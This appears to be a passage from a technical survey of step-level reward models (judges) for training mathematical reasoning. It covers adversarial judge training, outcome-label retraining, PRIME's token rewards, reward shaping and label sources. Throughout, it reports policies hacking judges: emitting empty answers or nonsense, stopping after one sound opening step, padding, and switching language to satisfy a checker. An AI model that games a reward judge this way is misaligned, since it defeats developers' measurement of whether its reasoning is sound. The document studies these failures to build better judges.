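| Before the game | 70.8 | 74.2 | 67.8 | 64.0 | 45.9 |
| After round 1 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 59.4 | 49.3 | 68.4 |
| After round 2 | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 52.8 | 68.2 |

Training on planted errors clearly carried over to errors that models made on their own. The final judge did better on ProcessBench than a judge trained on PRM800K's human labels (69.7) and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (75.2), whose output was the basis for its first critiques.

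On DeltaBench, the judge's average score improved because it accepted many more correct steps, but it caught fewer errors than before the game. This may make it a worse source of rewards, since policies exploit the steps that a judge overrates. SPC trained on short solutions, so DeltaBench's unfamiliar style may partly explain the drop in errors caught.

Most of the improvement on ProcessBench came in the first round. Chen and colleagues next matched the new generator against the new judge, but the generator won only 13.2% of games. Training on those games lowered the judge's score from 76.8 to 72.0, which they attribute to the imbalance. They then matched the new generator against the original judge, and it won 32.5% of games. Retraining the original judge on the data from both rounds produced the final score of 77.7.

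The result casts doubt on the idea of an endless contest, because an opponent that falls behind can do harm. It also means that the final judge never trained on errors chosen to fool an improved version of itself. Some of the last 0.9 points may have come simply from having about twice as much data.

Chen and colleagues used the judge only to guide search and did not train a policy on its scores. When the judge rejected a step as faulty, the solver tried again. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the solver, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 78.0% to 83.0%, compared with 82.8% for the judge trained on human labels. With a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 92.3% on MATH-500 but fell from 53.8% to 52.6% on AIME 2024.

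### Do planted errors resemble a policy's own?

An opponent is useful for reinforcement learning only if practice on its errors prepares the judge for what a policy will write. The closest evidence comes from a study of models correcting themselves, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. They planted errors in a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with an acknowledgment of the mistake and then the correct step.

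The researchers then stopped solutions right after an error and checked whether the model flagged a mistake. Some errors were planted, and others came from a model trained the same way on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Models' own errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

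The planted errors in multiplication were fairly realistic. When Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 of them for each of 100 solutions, they found the model's exact error at least 95% of the time. The model had therefore practised on the right kinds of error, but it still failed to notice many of its own. Even Qwen2.5, which recognised 78% of its own multiplication errors, corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original error.

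Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a program plants errors at random places, while a model errs where the problem makes a particular mistake likely. The model may then make the same mistake when it checks its work. A separate judge need not share this weakness, though it is more likely to if it and the policy come from the same starting model. SPC's results on ProcessBench suggest that training on planted errors can help a judge catch other models' mistakes.

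Planted errors also reflect the method that produced them. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a judge on 20,000 artificial errors in symbolic logic. The rule templates produce some types of error more often than others, and the researchers adjusted the mix to keep the common types from dominating. Neither the templates nor the adjustment was based on how often a policy makes each error. The same caution applies to tests that use planted errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), model-written critiques caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but an inserted bug may be easier or harder to find than one a model wrote by accident.

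A policy under reward pressure also differs from APRM's generator in that it can exploit a judge without writing anything false. It can stop after one introductory sentence, as Tiwari and colleagues' policy did, or pad a solution with confident checks. APRM's generator would never practise these tricks, because it rewrites one step at a time, stays close to the original, and loses a point whenever the result is still true. APRM counts a harmless but useless sentence as a correct step, so a perfect APRM judge would approve it.

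Policies can also adapt to a checker in ways unrelated to reasoning errors. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a policy that began answering in Chinese because the checker was rejecting English answers, and another that added a box around its answers to satisfy a checking program. But some of a checker's mistakes do little harm. In one case from the survey, faulty programming tests inflated the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, apparently because the policy couldn't learn to exploit them. An opponent may therefore target weaknesses that a policy would never use.

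A direct test would train one policy against a judge that had faced an opponent and another against a judge that hadn't, with no answer reward in either run. People would then label the steps that each judge scored highly at the end of training. Juneja and colleagues' GRPO runs come closest to this test, but they kept the answer reward and measured only final accuracy.

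## Does a judge retrained on final answers still judge the steps?

Most methods that keep a judge current retrain it on whether final answers are correct, because reinforcement learning already produces those labels. The effect on the judge depends on the solution it learns from.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound steps** | Retraining raises the score, as it should. | A last slip spoils good work. Retraining lowers the score of the whole solution, good steps included. |
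| **Unsound steps** | Retraining raises the score, although the reasoning is faulty. | Retraining lowers the score, as it should. |

The baker's problem can fill all four cells. With boxes of two, "24 − 10 = 14, so 7 boxes" has sound steps and the right answer. If the policy gets to 14 and then writes "8 boxes", three sound lines are followed by a wrong answer, which puts the solution in the top right. That last line is itself a faulty step, so the top right cell really means "sound until the end". The familiar error, "24 − 10 = 15", still gives 7 boxes of two, so it belongs in the bottom left. With boxes of five, the same error gives the wrong answer and belongs in the bottom right.

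The exploits that refreshing the judge is known to fix are all in the bottom right cell. They include empty answers, padding around a wrong result, and anything else that scores well but fails the answer check. Monte Carlo labels also help with the top right cell. Most continuations from "14 rolls remain" reach the right answer, so the early steps get good labels even if one attempt ends in a wrong answer. Neither final-answer labels nor Monte Carlo labels help with the bottom left cell.

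### One hundred solutions

Suppose a policy writes 100 solutions, of which 40 have sound reasoning and the right answer, 10 have unsound reasoning but the right answer, and 50 have unsound reasoning and the wrong answer. Three judges grade them, and each gives a final verdict that training compares with the outcome label.

| Judge | Sound and right (40) | Unsound but right (10) | Unsound and wrong (50) | Verdicts that match the outcome |
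|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every unsound solution | Pass | Fail | Fail | 90 |
| Predicts the answer and ignores the steps | Pass | Pass | Fail | 100 |
| Flags the faulty step, then predicts the answer | Pass | Pass, with a flag | Fail, with a flag | 100 |

The strict judge loses reward on ten solutions, even though it is right about the steps in all ten, so every correction from the outcome labels makes it worse at judging reasoning. A developer would want the judge that flags faulty steps, but it earns exactly as much reward as the judge that ignores them, so training on outcome reward does not favor either one.

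The same pressure acts on a judge that outputs a probability. If the judge can only distinguish sound solutions from unsound ones, its best estimate of the chance that an unsound solution reaches the right answer is 10 in 60, or about 17%. It gives that low score even to the ten that do reach the right answer, so it grades steps well because it predicts answers poorly. If it learns which faults leave the answer intact, its predictions improve and those ten unsound solutions get high scores.

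Refreshing can have this effect even if the judge learns nothing new about faults. Suppose reinforcement learning on final answers works, and the policy's next 100 solutions are 80 sound and right, 10 unsound but right, and 10 unsound and wrong. The best estimate of the chance that an unsound solution is right is now 10 in 20. The policy makes fewer of the mistakes that led to wrong answers, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes don't affect the answer, and a judge refreshed on these solutions becomes more lenient towards all the remaining mistakes.

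*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that step judges often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, whether they output numbers or write critiques. It attributes this partly to training data in which good steps far outnumber bad ones. Outcome labels would worsen that imbalance by marking every step as good whenever flawed reasoning reaches the right answer.

### How often do right answers hide faulty steps?

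This problem matters little if such solutions are rare. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected solutions from twelve open models and had experts with doctoral-level mathematics mark the first error in each, requiring at least three annotators to agree. The benchmark contains equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, so its counts also show how often a perfect judge of soundness would agree with the outcome labels.

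| Problem set | Right-answer solutions checked | With a faulty step | Agreement of a perfect soundness judge with outcome labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 3.5% | 98% |
| MATH | 500 | 18.8% | 91% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 32.2% | 84% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 51.8% | 74% |

In the invented example, 10 of the 50 solutions with right answers are unsound, which is close to the MATH figure. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, more than half of the right answers rest on at least one faulty step, and training on final answers would mark a perfect step judge wrong about a quarter of the time. The share of right answers with faulty steps rose with difficulty for every model, and no model was much worse than the rest.

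These figures depend on a broad definition of error. Annotators could mark a step as wrong for omitting a necessary condition or justification, and solutions to Olympiad problems have many places where that can happen. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators could not agree, which may have removed the hardest cases. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may have different rates.

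A later study, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), found far less of this. Mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500 for every model it tested. The grader was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each solution with a reference solution. Gemini may have missed faults that the experts would have caught, or applied a looser standard, or the tested models may have reasoned better. The study's explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one. This is persuasive for a wild guess, but less so for a small error that rounding removes, like the baker's.

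### What the token rewards add up to

For PRIME's implicit rewards, there is a more exact argument that retraining on outcomes leaves no separate signal about steps. As before, r(y_s) is the reward of token s and r(y) is the sum over the whole attempt, which PRIME fits to the outcome label. Leave out discounting and baselines for now, and hold the judge fixed while the policy takes one step. The average push on the policy's parameters θ from the token rewards is then

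E[Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | y_<t) × Σ_{s≥t} r(y_s)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Each token's probability goes up or down according to the rewards from that token onward.

The rewards before token t, which add up to v_t, are missing from the inner sum. Adding them changes nothing on average. The policy has already written the earlier text when it chooses token t, so v_t is the same whichever token comes next, and

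Σ π_θ(y_t | y_<t) ∇log π_θ(y_t | y_<t) = ∇ Σ π_θ(y_t | y_<t) = ∇1 = 0,

with both sums running over all possible next tokens. The inner sum can therefore become the total r(y), which gives

E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] = ∇E[r(y)].

On average, then, a reward for every token pushes the policy in the same direction as a single reward of r(y) at the end. The total also has a plain meaning. PRIME's loss treats σ(r(y)) as the predicted probability p that the answer is right, so

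r(y) = log[p ÷ (1 − p)],

which is the outcome classifier's logit. The policy already receives the outcome label as a separate reward. The token rewards add a prediction of that label.

The baker's problem shows how rewards for later tokens can cancel the penalty for a wrong step. Suppose two attempts are identical up to "24 − 10 =". One continues with "14", which earns 0.1, and its later tokens earn nothing. The other continues with "15", which earns −0.5, but its later tokens earn 0.6. Both attempts reach 7 boxes, and the judge gives them the same total because it predicts a right answer for both. Each attempt earns 0.1 from the disputed number onward, so training doesn't discourage the policy from writing "15".

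The low token reward would discourage the slip only if it also lowered the total, which happens when the judge is unsure whether the slip will spoil the answer. As the judge gets better at predicting outcomes, the difference between the two totals shrinks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who designed STRIDE, objected that a judge's step rewards are hard to align with the outcome. PRIME's token rewards have the opposite problem, because their sum is aligned with the outcome by construction.

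*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* gives a related result about partial solutions. The sum of token rewards up to token t equals

β log E[exp(r(y) ÷ β)],

where the average runs over ways the reference model might continue from that point. This quantity lies between the average score of those continuations and the highest. It approaches the average as β becomes very large and the highest as β approaches zero, which makes it a relative of *Math-Shepherd*'s soft and hard labels. A token's reward is the change in this quantity, so it measures whether the token improved the prospects of the attempt. An invalid step that leaves the prospects unchanged earns zero.

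The identity holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it can't show that r(y) is a good prediction. It also limits how good the prediction can be. Before the first token the partial sum is zero, so the average of exp(r(y) ÷ β) over the reference model's attempts must equal 1. If half of those attempts at a problem are right and all get the same score, that score can't exceed β log 2. With β = 0.05, the limit is about 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted 51% chance of being right. The judge must therefore separate right attempts from wrong ones mainly by lowering the scores of the wrong ones, and its logit is more useful for ranking attempts than as a probability.

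### Where the derivation stops being exact

Discounting weakens the result. Cui and colleagues include a factor γ in PRIME's formula that can shrink the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and the 0.6 arrives ten tokens after "15", it counts as only 0.21, so the faulty branch totals −0.29 while the sound one still totals 0.1. The judge's low score for "15" now affects the policy. The same discount would also favor a bad token that the judge scored too high, so it improves the reasoning only if the local rewards track soundness.

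Clipping has a smaller effect. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction given by its advantage, PRIME's update stops pushing it further on that batch. At the first update on a batch, no probabilities have moved yet, so the derivation holds. In later updates, the individual token rewards influence which tokens reach the limit.

PRIME's baseline also adds a preference about length. It subtracts b_p, the average token reward in the other attempts, from every token. Summed over an attempt, the quantity that the policy raises becomes

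r(y) − b_p × number of tokens.

If the other attempts average a total of 2.2 over 1,390 tokens, b_p is about 0.0016, and 300 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.47. If their totals are negative, extra tokens raise the reward instead. This changes the policy's objective in a way unrelated to whether its steps are valid.

The derivation also describes averages, but PRIME samples only four attempts per problem. With so few attempts, token rewards can change how noisy the updates are and how quickly the policy learns, which may explain some of PRIME's gains. Noise can also hurt learning, and *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* reports that token-level implicit rewards often have high variance in multi-turn conversations.

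The argument does not apply to Tango's rewards, because its judge marks each step separately and no formula ties those marks to its final verdict. Without the group normalisation, a judge that flagged the baker's third step would give that solution a total step reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a sound solution, even if it predicted a right answer for both. Those marks would reward a policy for writing sound steps. But Tango rewards its judge only for the final verdict and the format, so the judge in the table that flags faulty steps has no advantage over one that marks every step of a right-looking solution as correct.

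### Reward shaping keeps the best policy the same

The cancelling of early and late rewards resembles potential-based reward shaping, the technique that Cui and colleagues used to interpret PRIME. Developers of reinforcement learning systems have long added small rewards for progress, and these can mislead. An agent rewarded for moving towards a goal might circle back and approach it again and again. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. It uses a potential Φ, which is any estimate of how promising a state is, and pays

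F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Adding F never changes which policies are best, according to their theorem as stated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A transition-based reward must also take this form, apart from added constants and rescaling, for the guarantee to cover every possible task.

The proof is a telescoping sum. Without discounting, the extra rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, so the middle potentials cancel and leave Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ(end) is always zero, every attempt at the problem gains or loses the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the general version, in which the total reward of any trajectory shifts by the potential of its starting state. The ranking of all policies therefore stays the same. A policy can't gain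 by going in circles, and in a reasoning task it couldn't gain by padding a solution with confident checks.

According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential must be zero in every final state when attempts have a limited length, but the guarantee still holds if the potential changes over time. A developer could therefore use a step judge as the potential and update it as often as they liked, and in theory the judge's mistakes would not change which policy is best.

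A developer who cares about reasoning wants to change which policy is best. Under an outcome reward, a policy that always writes sound solutions and one that always reaches the right answer through faulty steps both get the highest score. Shaping could help the policy learn faster, but it preserves this tie, so it offers no lasting reason to prefer sound solutions.

PRIME doesn't meet the condition, because its potential ends at r(y) instead of zero. A developer could fix that by subtracting r(y) from the last token's reward. The token rewards in every attempt would then add up to zero, and by the derivation above, their average effect on the policy would be zero too. Neither version rewards a step for being sound.

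Shaping can still be worthwhile for other reasons. *SHAPE* (2026) defines the potential of a partial solution as its estimated value and rewards each segment for the gain in potential. It uses a discount that depends on length, whereas the classic theorem assumes a fixed one. The method improved accuracy on several benchmarks and used far fewer tokens.

### What Monte Carlo labels teach a judge

Monte Carlo labeling looks more like step supervision because it labels every step. But in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that training on these labels turns a step judge into a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed instead of assessing the current step.

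"The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning" compares three sources of training labels by testing judges on ProcessBench. Two judges trained on the same 860,000 solutions and differed only in how the solutions were labelled. The average F₁ was 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels and 46.5 with labels from a large language model that read each step. A third judge, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, reached 56.5 with fewer than a third as many solutions, though those solutions came from a different source.

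The results for each problem set partly fit the theory. On GSM8K, where solutions with right answers seldom contain faulty steps, the judge trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 74.0, and the judge trained on the language model's labels scored 60.9. On Omni-MATH, where about half of such solutions contain faulty steps, the Monte Carlo judge scored 19.8 and the other scored 36.1. But leniency can't be the whole explanation, because the Monte Carlo judge also accepted only 54% of the error-free solutions to Omni-MATH problems, while the other judge accepted 95%. On hard problems, the completer often fails even from a sound step, so Monte Carlo labeling also marks sound steps as faulty.

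The ranking reversed when the judges had to choose the best of eight finished answers. Monte Carlo labels gave 65.9% accuracy, the language model's labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, and picking the most common answer beat all three with 66.2%. Still, a developer who selected judges by this test would have chosen the Monte Carlo judge, which was the worst at finding errors.

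ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite an error in their steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report how often various judges find the first error in these solutions, and the next table pools their results. For comparison, the table also gives the rate for solutions with wrong answers, calculated by subtraction from the published accuracies and weighted to the same mix of problem sets. EurusPRM is the implicit judge that Cui and colleagues trained separately for their fixed-judge comparison.

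| Judge | Labels | Error found, right answer | Error found, wrong answer | Sound solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 14% | 16% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 4% | 10% | 95% |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | Final answers | 21% | 26% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | People | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo, where a language model agreed | 56% | 58% | 88% |

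All five judges do worse when the final answer is right, but by different amounts. The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison because both judges started from the same model. The judge trained on Monte Carlo labels found 19 of the 521 hidden errors, while the one trained on human labels found 174. The Monte Carlo judge is weak at finding errors of any kind, but its success rate also falls by more than half when the answer is right, compared with less than a tenth for the judge trained on human labels.

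EurusPRM's 21% catch rate overstates its ability to find hidden errors. It also reports errors in more than two-thirds of the sound solutions, so some of its catches are probably accidental. A developer who started a refresh from a judge like this would begin with poor step judgements, and outcome labels would do nothing to help it catch the 79% of hidden errors it misses.

EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd's judge and the larger Skywork judge give their lowest step score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. This suggests that they rely heavily on the result, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues describe it as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. A less worrying explanation is that a judge which predicts success is most certain at the end. Under either explanation, a low score for the last step is a poor guide to where the reasoning went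 wrong.

The best way to combine the step scores also depends on the labels. Using only the last score worked better than taking the product or the lowest score for judges trained on Monte Carlo labels, but worse for judges trained on human or model-written labels. This would be expected if judges trained on Monte Carlo labels predict the final result, since their last prediction is based on the whole solution, while the other judges assess each step separately.

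More recent work still finds step labels hard to replace. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a judge trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F₁ on ProcessBench. The paper's method beat a conventionally supervised judge trained in the same set-up by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained with much more step supervision, was the strongest overall.

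### Can a judge learn to check steps anyway?

Outcome training may still teach a judge to assess steps. The judges in PRIME and Tango don't see the reference answer, and checking the steps is an obvious way to predict whether the policy's answer is right. A judge that has seen many subtraction errors lead to wrong answers may also mark down "24 − 10 = 15" in the rare problem where the error doesn't affect the final answer. Step accuracy would then rise without being rewarded.

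Some results suggest that a judge trained on final answers can still judge steps. Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained judges agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels they were trained on. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model that gives one score to a complete solution, by feeding it each solution one step at a time. Its average F₁ on ProcessBench was 38.9, higher than that of Math-Shepherd's judge (31.5) or EurusPRM (31.2), which are both designed to grade steps. Its lead may be due to its size, which is about ten times theirs.

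*RL Tango* makes the strongest claim, that its judge progressively learned to grade steps accurately. On OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the judge's F₁ was about five points higher than that of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a much larger prompted model. These are the sets in which solutions with right answers most often contain faulty steps. But a judge can get a good F₁ without finding those errors. Of the 759 faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems, 500 have wrong answers, and all the errors a judge catches could be in those 500. The last-letter task doesn't settle the question either, because solutions with right answers but faulty steps are rare there.

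A second experiment in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a reason for doubt. Judges that compared two responses often picked the one people preferred while giving a flawed critique. The paper attributes the rarity of such mismatches in mathematics to the large number of possible answers, but a choice between two responses has only two. A judge that must say whether a solution is right or wrong also has only two options. It can be correct half the time by guessing on a balanced set, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that its critique was sound. In the experiment, when the verdict was wrong, the critique almost always was too, so outcome reward at least penalises a good share of bad critiques.

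A capable judge can also skip the steps by solving the problem itself and comparing its answer with the policy's. The argument that a judge must check steps is therefore strongest when the judge finds checking a solution easier than producing one. As joint training makes the judge better at mathematics, this shortcut becomes more reliable, and the judge gains less reward from reading the steps carefully. This effect is inferred from how the reward works, not measured, but a developer could look for it by checking whether the judge's written analyses start with a fresh solution instead of the policy's first step.

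Measuring this directly would also take little work, because ProcessBench already has expert labels for 521 solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and 1,179 whose reasoning is sound. A developer could save the judge after each retraining, run every version on both groups, and plot the share of hidden errors found alongside the share of sound solutions accepted. If the judge got better at finding hidden errors as its accuracy on final answers rose, training on final answers would also be improving its step checking. If it got worse, retraining would only be making it better at predicting whether the final answer is right. The test set would also need some of the current policy's solutions, since a judge can stay accurate on text from 2024 while becoming less accurate on the text it now grades.

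## What else can a step judge be retrained on?

A judge needs labels that depend on the step itself to learn that the baker's "24 − 10 = 15" is an error even when the final number of boxes is correct. These labels can come from people, proof checkers, stronger judges or even a language model's own probabilities. These sources differ in how many of the policy's new attempts they can label and in which errors they miss.

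### Human labels on selected solutions

People can't mark every rollout, so a developer has to choose which ones to show them. Active learning means choosing those whose labels should improve the judge most. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) chose solutions that their current judge rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Unless the answer check had misgraded the solution, the judge must have overrated at least one of its steps. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid. The researchers retrained the judge several times as labels came in, but the model writing the solutions never changed.

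They estimated that labels on selected solutions were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones. That figure comes from a smaller experiment in which their largest judge replaced the human labellers, because repeating the human work would have cost too much. They also tried retraining the judge that selected the solutions, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't find, and the resulting judges were no better.

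A person's label doesn't depend on the final answer, but the final answer did affect which solutions were chosen for labelling. With boxes of two, the baker's solution has the right answer, so this selection rule would never send it to a labeller, however highly the judge rated it. A developer could reserve part of the labelling budget for high-scoring solutions with right answers. At the rates in ProcessBench, about one in two of those would contain a fault on Omni-MATH, but only about one in 29 on GSM8K, so the money is better spent on hard problems.

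Lightman and colleagues also found evidence that labels on reasoning are useful even when they aren't given step by step. They labelled the same solutions in three ways: step by step with the large judge, with one overall verdict from that judge, and with a check of the final answer. Judges trained on the step labels were best at picking right answers, and those trained on the answer check were worst. The researchers attribute the gap between the overall verdict and the answer check to solutions that reach the right answer through unsound reasoning.

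### Programs that check single steps

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, took their labels from two programs: Isabelle, which checks formal proofs, and Z3, which tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Their illustration starts from three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. Asked whether C follows, a model writes:

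1. A is true and A implies B, so B is true.
2. B is true and A implies B, so C is true.

C follows from the premises, so the answer is right, but step 2 uses the wrong premise. The solver checks whether a step's conclusion can be false when everything the step relies on is true. For step 1 this leads to a contradiction, so the step is valid. For step 2, B can be true while C is false, so the step is invalid.

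The researchers labelled 40,000 formal steps this way, half of them faulty, and trained two judges on them. The judges also got better at grading ordinary written mathematics. On ProcessBench, the chance that a judge scored a random correct step above a random faulty one (AUROC) rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for a Llama model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for a Qwen model. The gains were much smaller, 1.7 and 1.4 points, when the judges had to pick the best of seven solutions to mathematics problems.

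These programs are harder to use in a refresh because they read formal notation and most policies write in words. A developer can keep training the judge on formal exercises, but those won't contain the policy's latest ways of fooling the judge. The developer could instead translate each rollout into formal notation, but a translator could silently correct "24 − 10 = 15" to "24 − 10 = 14", and the faulty step would then be labeled as correct.

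A policy that writes formal proofs may not need a learned judge. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, rewarded a policy directly from the proof assistant Lean, which marks the sound steps of an attempt and the first one that fails. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly checks each step against the declared type of the operation it uses, and argues that learned step judges bring back the weaknesses that automatic answer checks had removed. Such a check covers only what someone has declared, so if subtracting rolls is declared to give a whole number, any whole number passes, including 15.

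Step labels also allow a better reward for a judge that writes its verdicts. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a verifier of written proofs labels every step and then gives an overall verdict. For a proof with an error, its step reward is

(share of correct steps it accepts) × (share of faulty steps it rejects).

In a four-step proof with one fault, a judge scores zero if it accepts every step (1 × 0) or rejects every step (0 × 1). It scores 2/3 if it finds the fault but also rejects one good step. The step reward makes up 70% of the total and the overall verdict 30%, but the whole reward is zero if the judge flags a step and still accepts the proof. Tango's reward, by contrast, gave a judge no credit for finding a fault when the final answer was still correct.

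### Labels from a stronger judge

A large reasoning model can read solutions in ordinary language and label far more of them than people can. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, reduced the amount of labelling by requesting labels only where their judge was uncertain. The judge had many output heads, each giving a probability that a step was correct. They sent a solution to a stronger model, QwQ-32B, for labelling if the average probability for any step up to the first predicted error was between 0.05 and 0.95, or if the heads disagreed by more than a small threshold.

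With half the labels, the judge matched the ProcessBench score of one trained on all 100,000 solutions (67.3). The researchers then applied the method to more than a million further solutions, and the final judge scored 75.0. They cite a score of 57.5 for a judge trained on the human labels in PRM800K, but PRM800K covers far fewer solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that a model's labels are better than a person's.

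Unlike the rule that Lightman and colleagues used, this one can select solutions with right answers. But it misses wrong steps that the judge is confident are right. If every head gives "24 − 10 = 15" a probability of 0.99, nobody asks for a label, yet a policy gets the most reward for writing steps that the judge confidently overrates. A mixture of both rules would still miss the baker's solution in that case, because the answer is right and the judge is sure.

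The labelling model can also be wrong. Kamoi and colleagues object that such labels merely distil the stronger model's abilities. Each round of retraining therefore makes the judge more like that model, including its mistakes. If the policy has found something that both models overrate, it can keep exploiting it however often the developer retrains the judge.

Audits suggest that agreement varies with the kind of step. *PRO-Step*, which trains a judge for models that look up documents before answering, also used labels from QwQ-32B. The research team's own labels matched 84% of them in a sample of 50 attempts. In a separate audit by frontier models, agreement beyond chance (κ, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The researchers note that reasoning steps made up a tenth of the audit, and that the standard for those steps,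 "new useful information", is subjective. It should be easier to agree on whether a subtraction is correct.

### Labels without annotators or answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gets its labels from the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. The method considers every possible position j for the first fault. It marks the earlier steps "+" and step j "−", and gives that position the score

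log p⁻(j) + Σ_{t<j} log p⁺(t),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the two marks. If there is no fault, every step gets "+" and the first term disappears.

Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to the baker's four steps. The probability that the first fault is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and the probability of no fault is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.15. The other positions have probabilities of about 0.1 each, so the first fault is most likely at step 3. The calculation doesn't directly use the number of boxes.

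The method scores about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train a judge to choose fault positions with high joint scores. The judge can exploit this score, which is only a proxy for correct marking, because a batch could score well simply by giving every solution the same mark, either a fault in the first step or no fault anywhere. The researchers therefore add a penalty when more than about three-quarters of a batch falls into those two patterns. They also give the judge a bonus for keeping its guesses spread out. When they made that bonus too small, the judge earned the highest joint scores but soon became almost certain of every guess.

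Both the scoring model and the judge were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised judge. The judge's average F₁ on ProcessBench was 48, up from 37 for the same language model scoring one solution at a time. But the judge located the first error in only 34% to 44% of faulty solutions, depending on the problem set. Nothing outside the language model corrects its errors, so if it scores a false step as correct, the judge probably will too. *ScalePRM* (2025) also aims to label steps without people or reference answers. It generates several verifications of each solution, but adding more can't remove a mistake that all of them share.

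### Two judges under the same pressure

The researchers compared their unsupervised judge with a supervised one trained on the same PRM800K solutions plus their human labels. They used each judge as a reward, with three random seeds per setting. Neither judge changed during these runs, so the experiment tests the effect of the labels, not of updating a judge during training. The table shows accuracy averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

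| Policy | Answer check only | Supervised judge only | Unsupervised judge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Hacked too early to test | 48.6, before hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Hacked too early to test | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, before hacking | 47.3 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math policies finished training against the unsupervised judge with no sign of hacking, but Qwen2.5-7B hacked both judges. When trained against the supervised judge, it began writing empty answers or nonsense around iteration 30, which the judge scored at about 0.65. When trained against the unsupervised judge, it collapsed around iteration 100 and began writing one short, correct opening step and then stopping. For example, when asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that there were two cases to consider, which the judge scored 0.99.

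A third judge was trained by the supervised procedure on the unsupervised judge's labels. The model it graded produced the single long step described earlier, which in the published example contained a correct and complete solution. The researchers conclude that the type of hacking depends mainly on the labels. The change from empty answers to full solutions supports this, but the training procedure must also matter, because the unsupervised judge and the third judge led to different behaviour.

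The only step, the opening one, was sound, so more accurate step labels would not have prevented the hacking. The remedy, as for the one-sentence attempts in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, is to require every attempt to reach an answer. The researchers added an answer check for 10% of the problems, but it didn't reliably prevent or delay hacking. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hacking began earlier with the check than without it.

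### Learning from the judge's own mistakes

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, ask how well a judge could learn if it had perfect step labels. In their model, the judge reads an attempt and either names the first faulty step or accepts the whole attempt. An oracle, such as a human expert, then reveals where the first faulty step really is, if there is one. The judge makes a completeness mistake if it names a step too early, and a soundness mistake, which lets a policy earn reward for bad steps, if it names one too late or misses the fault entirely.

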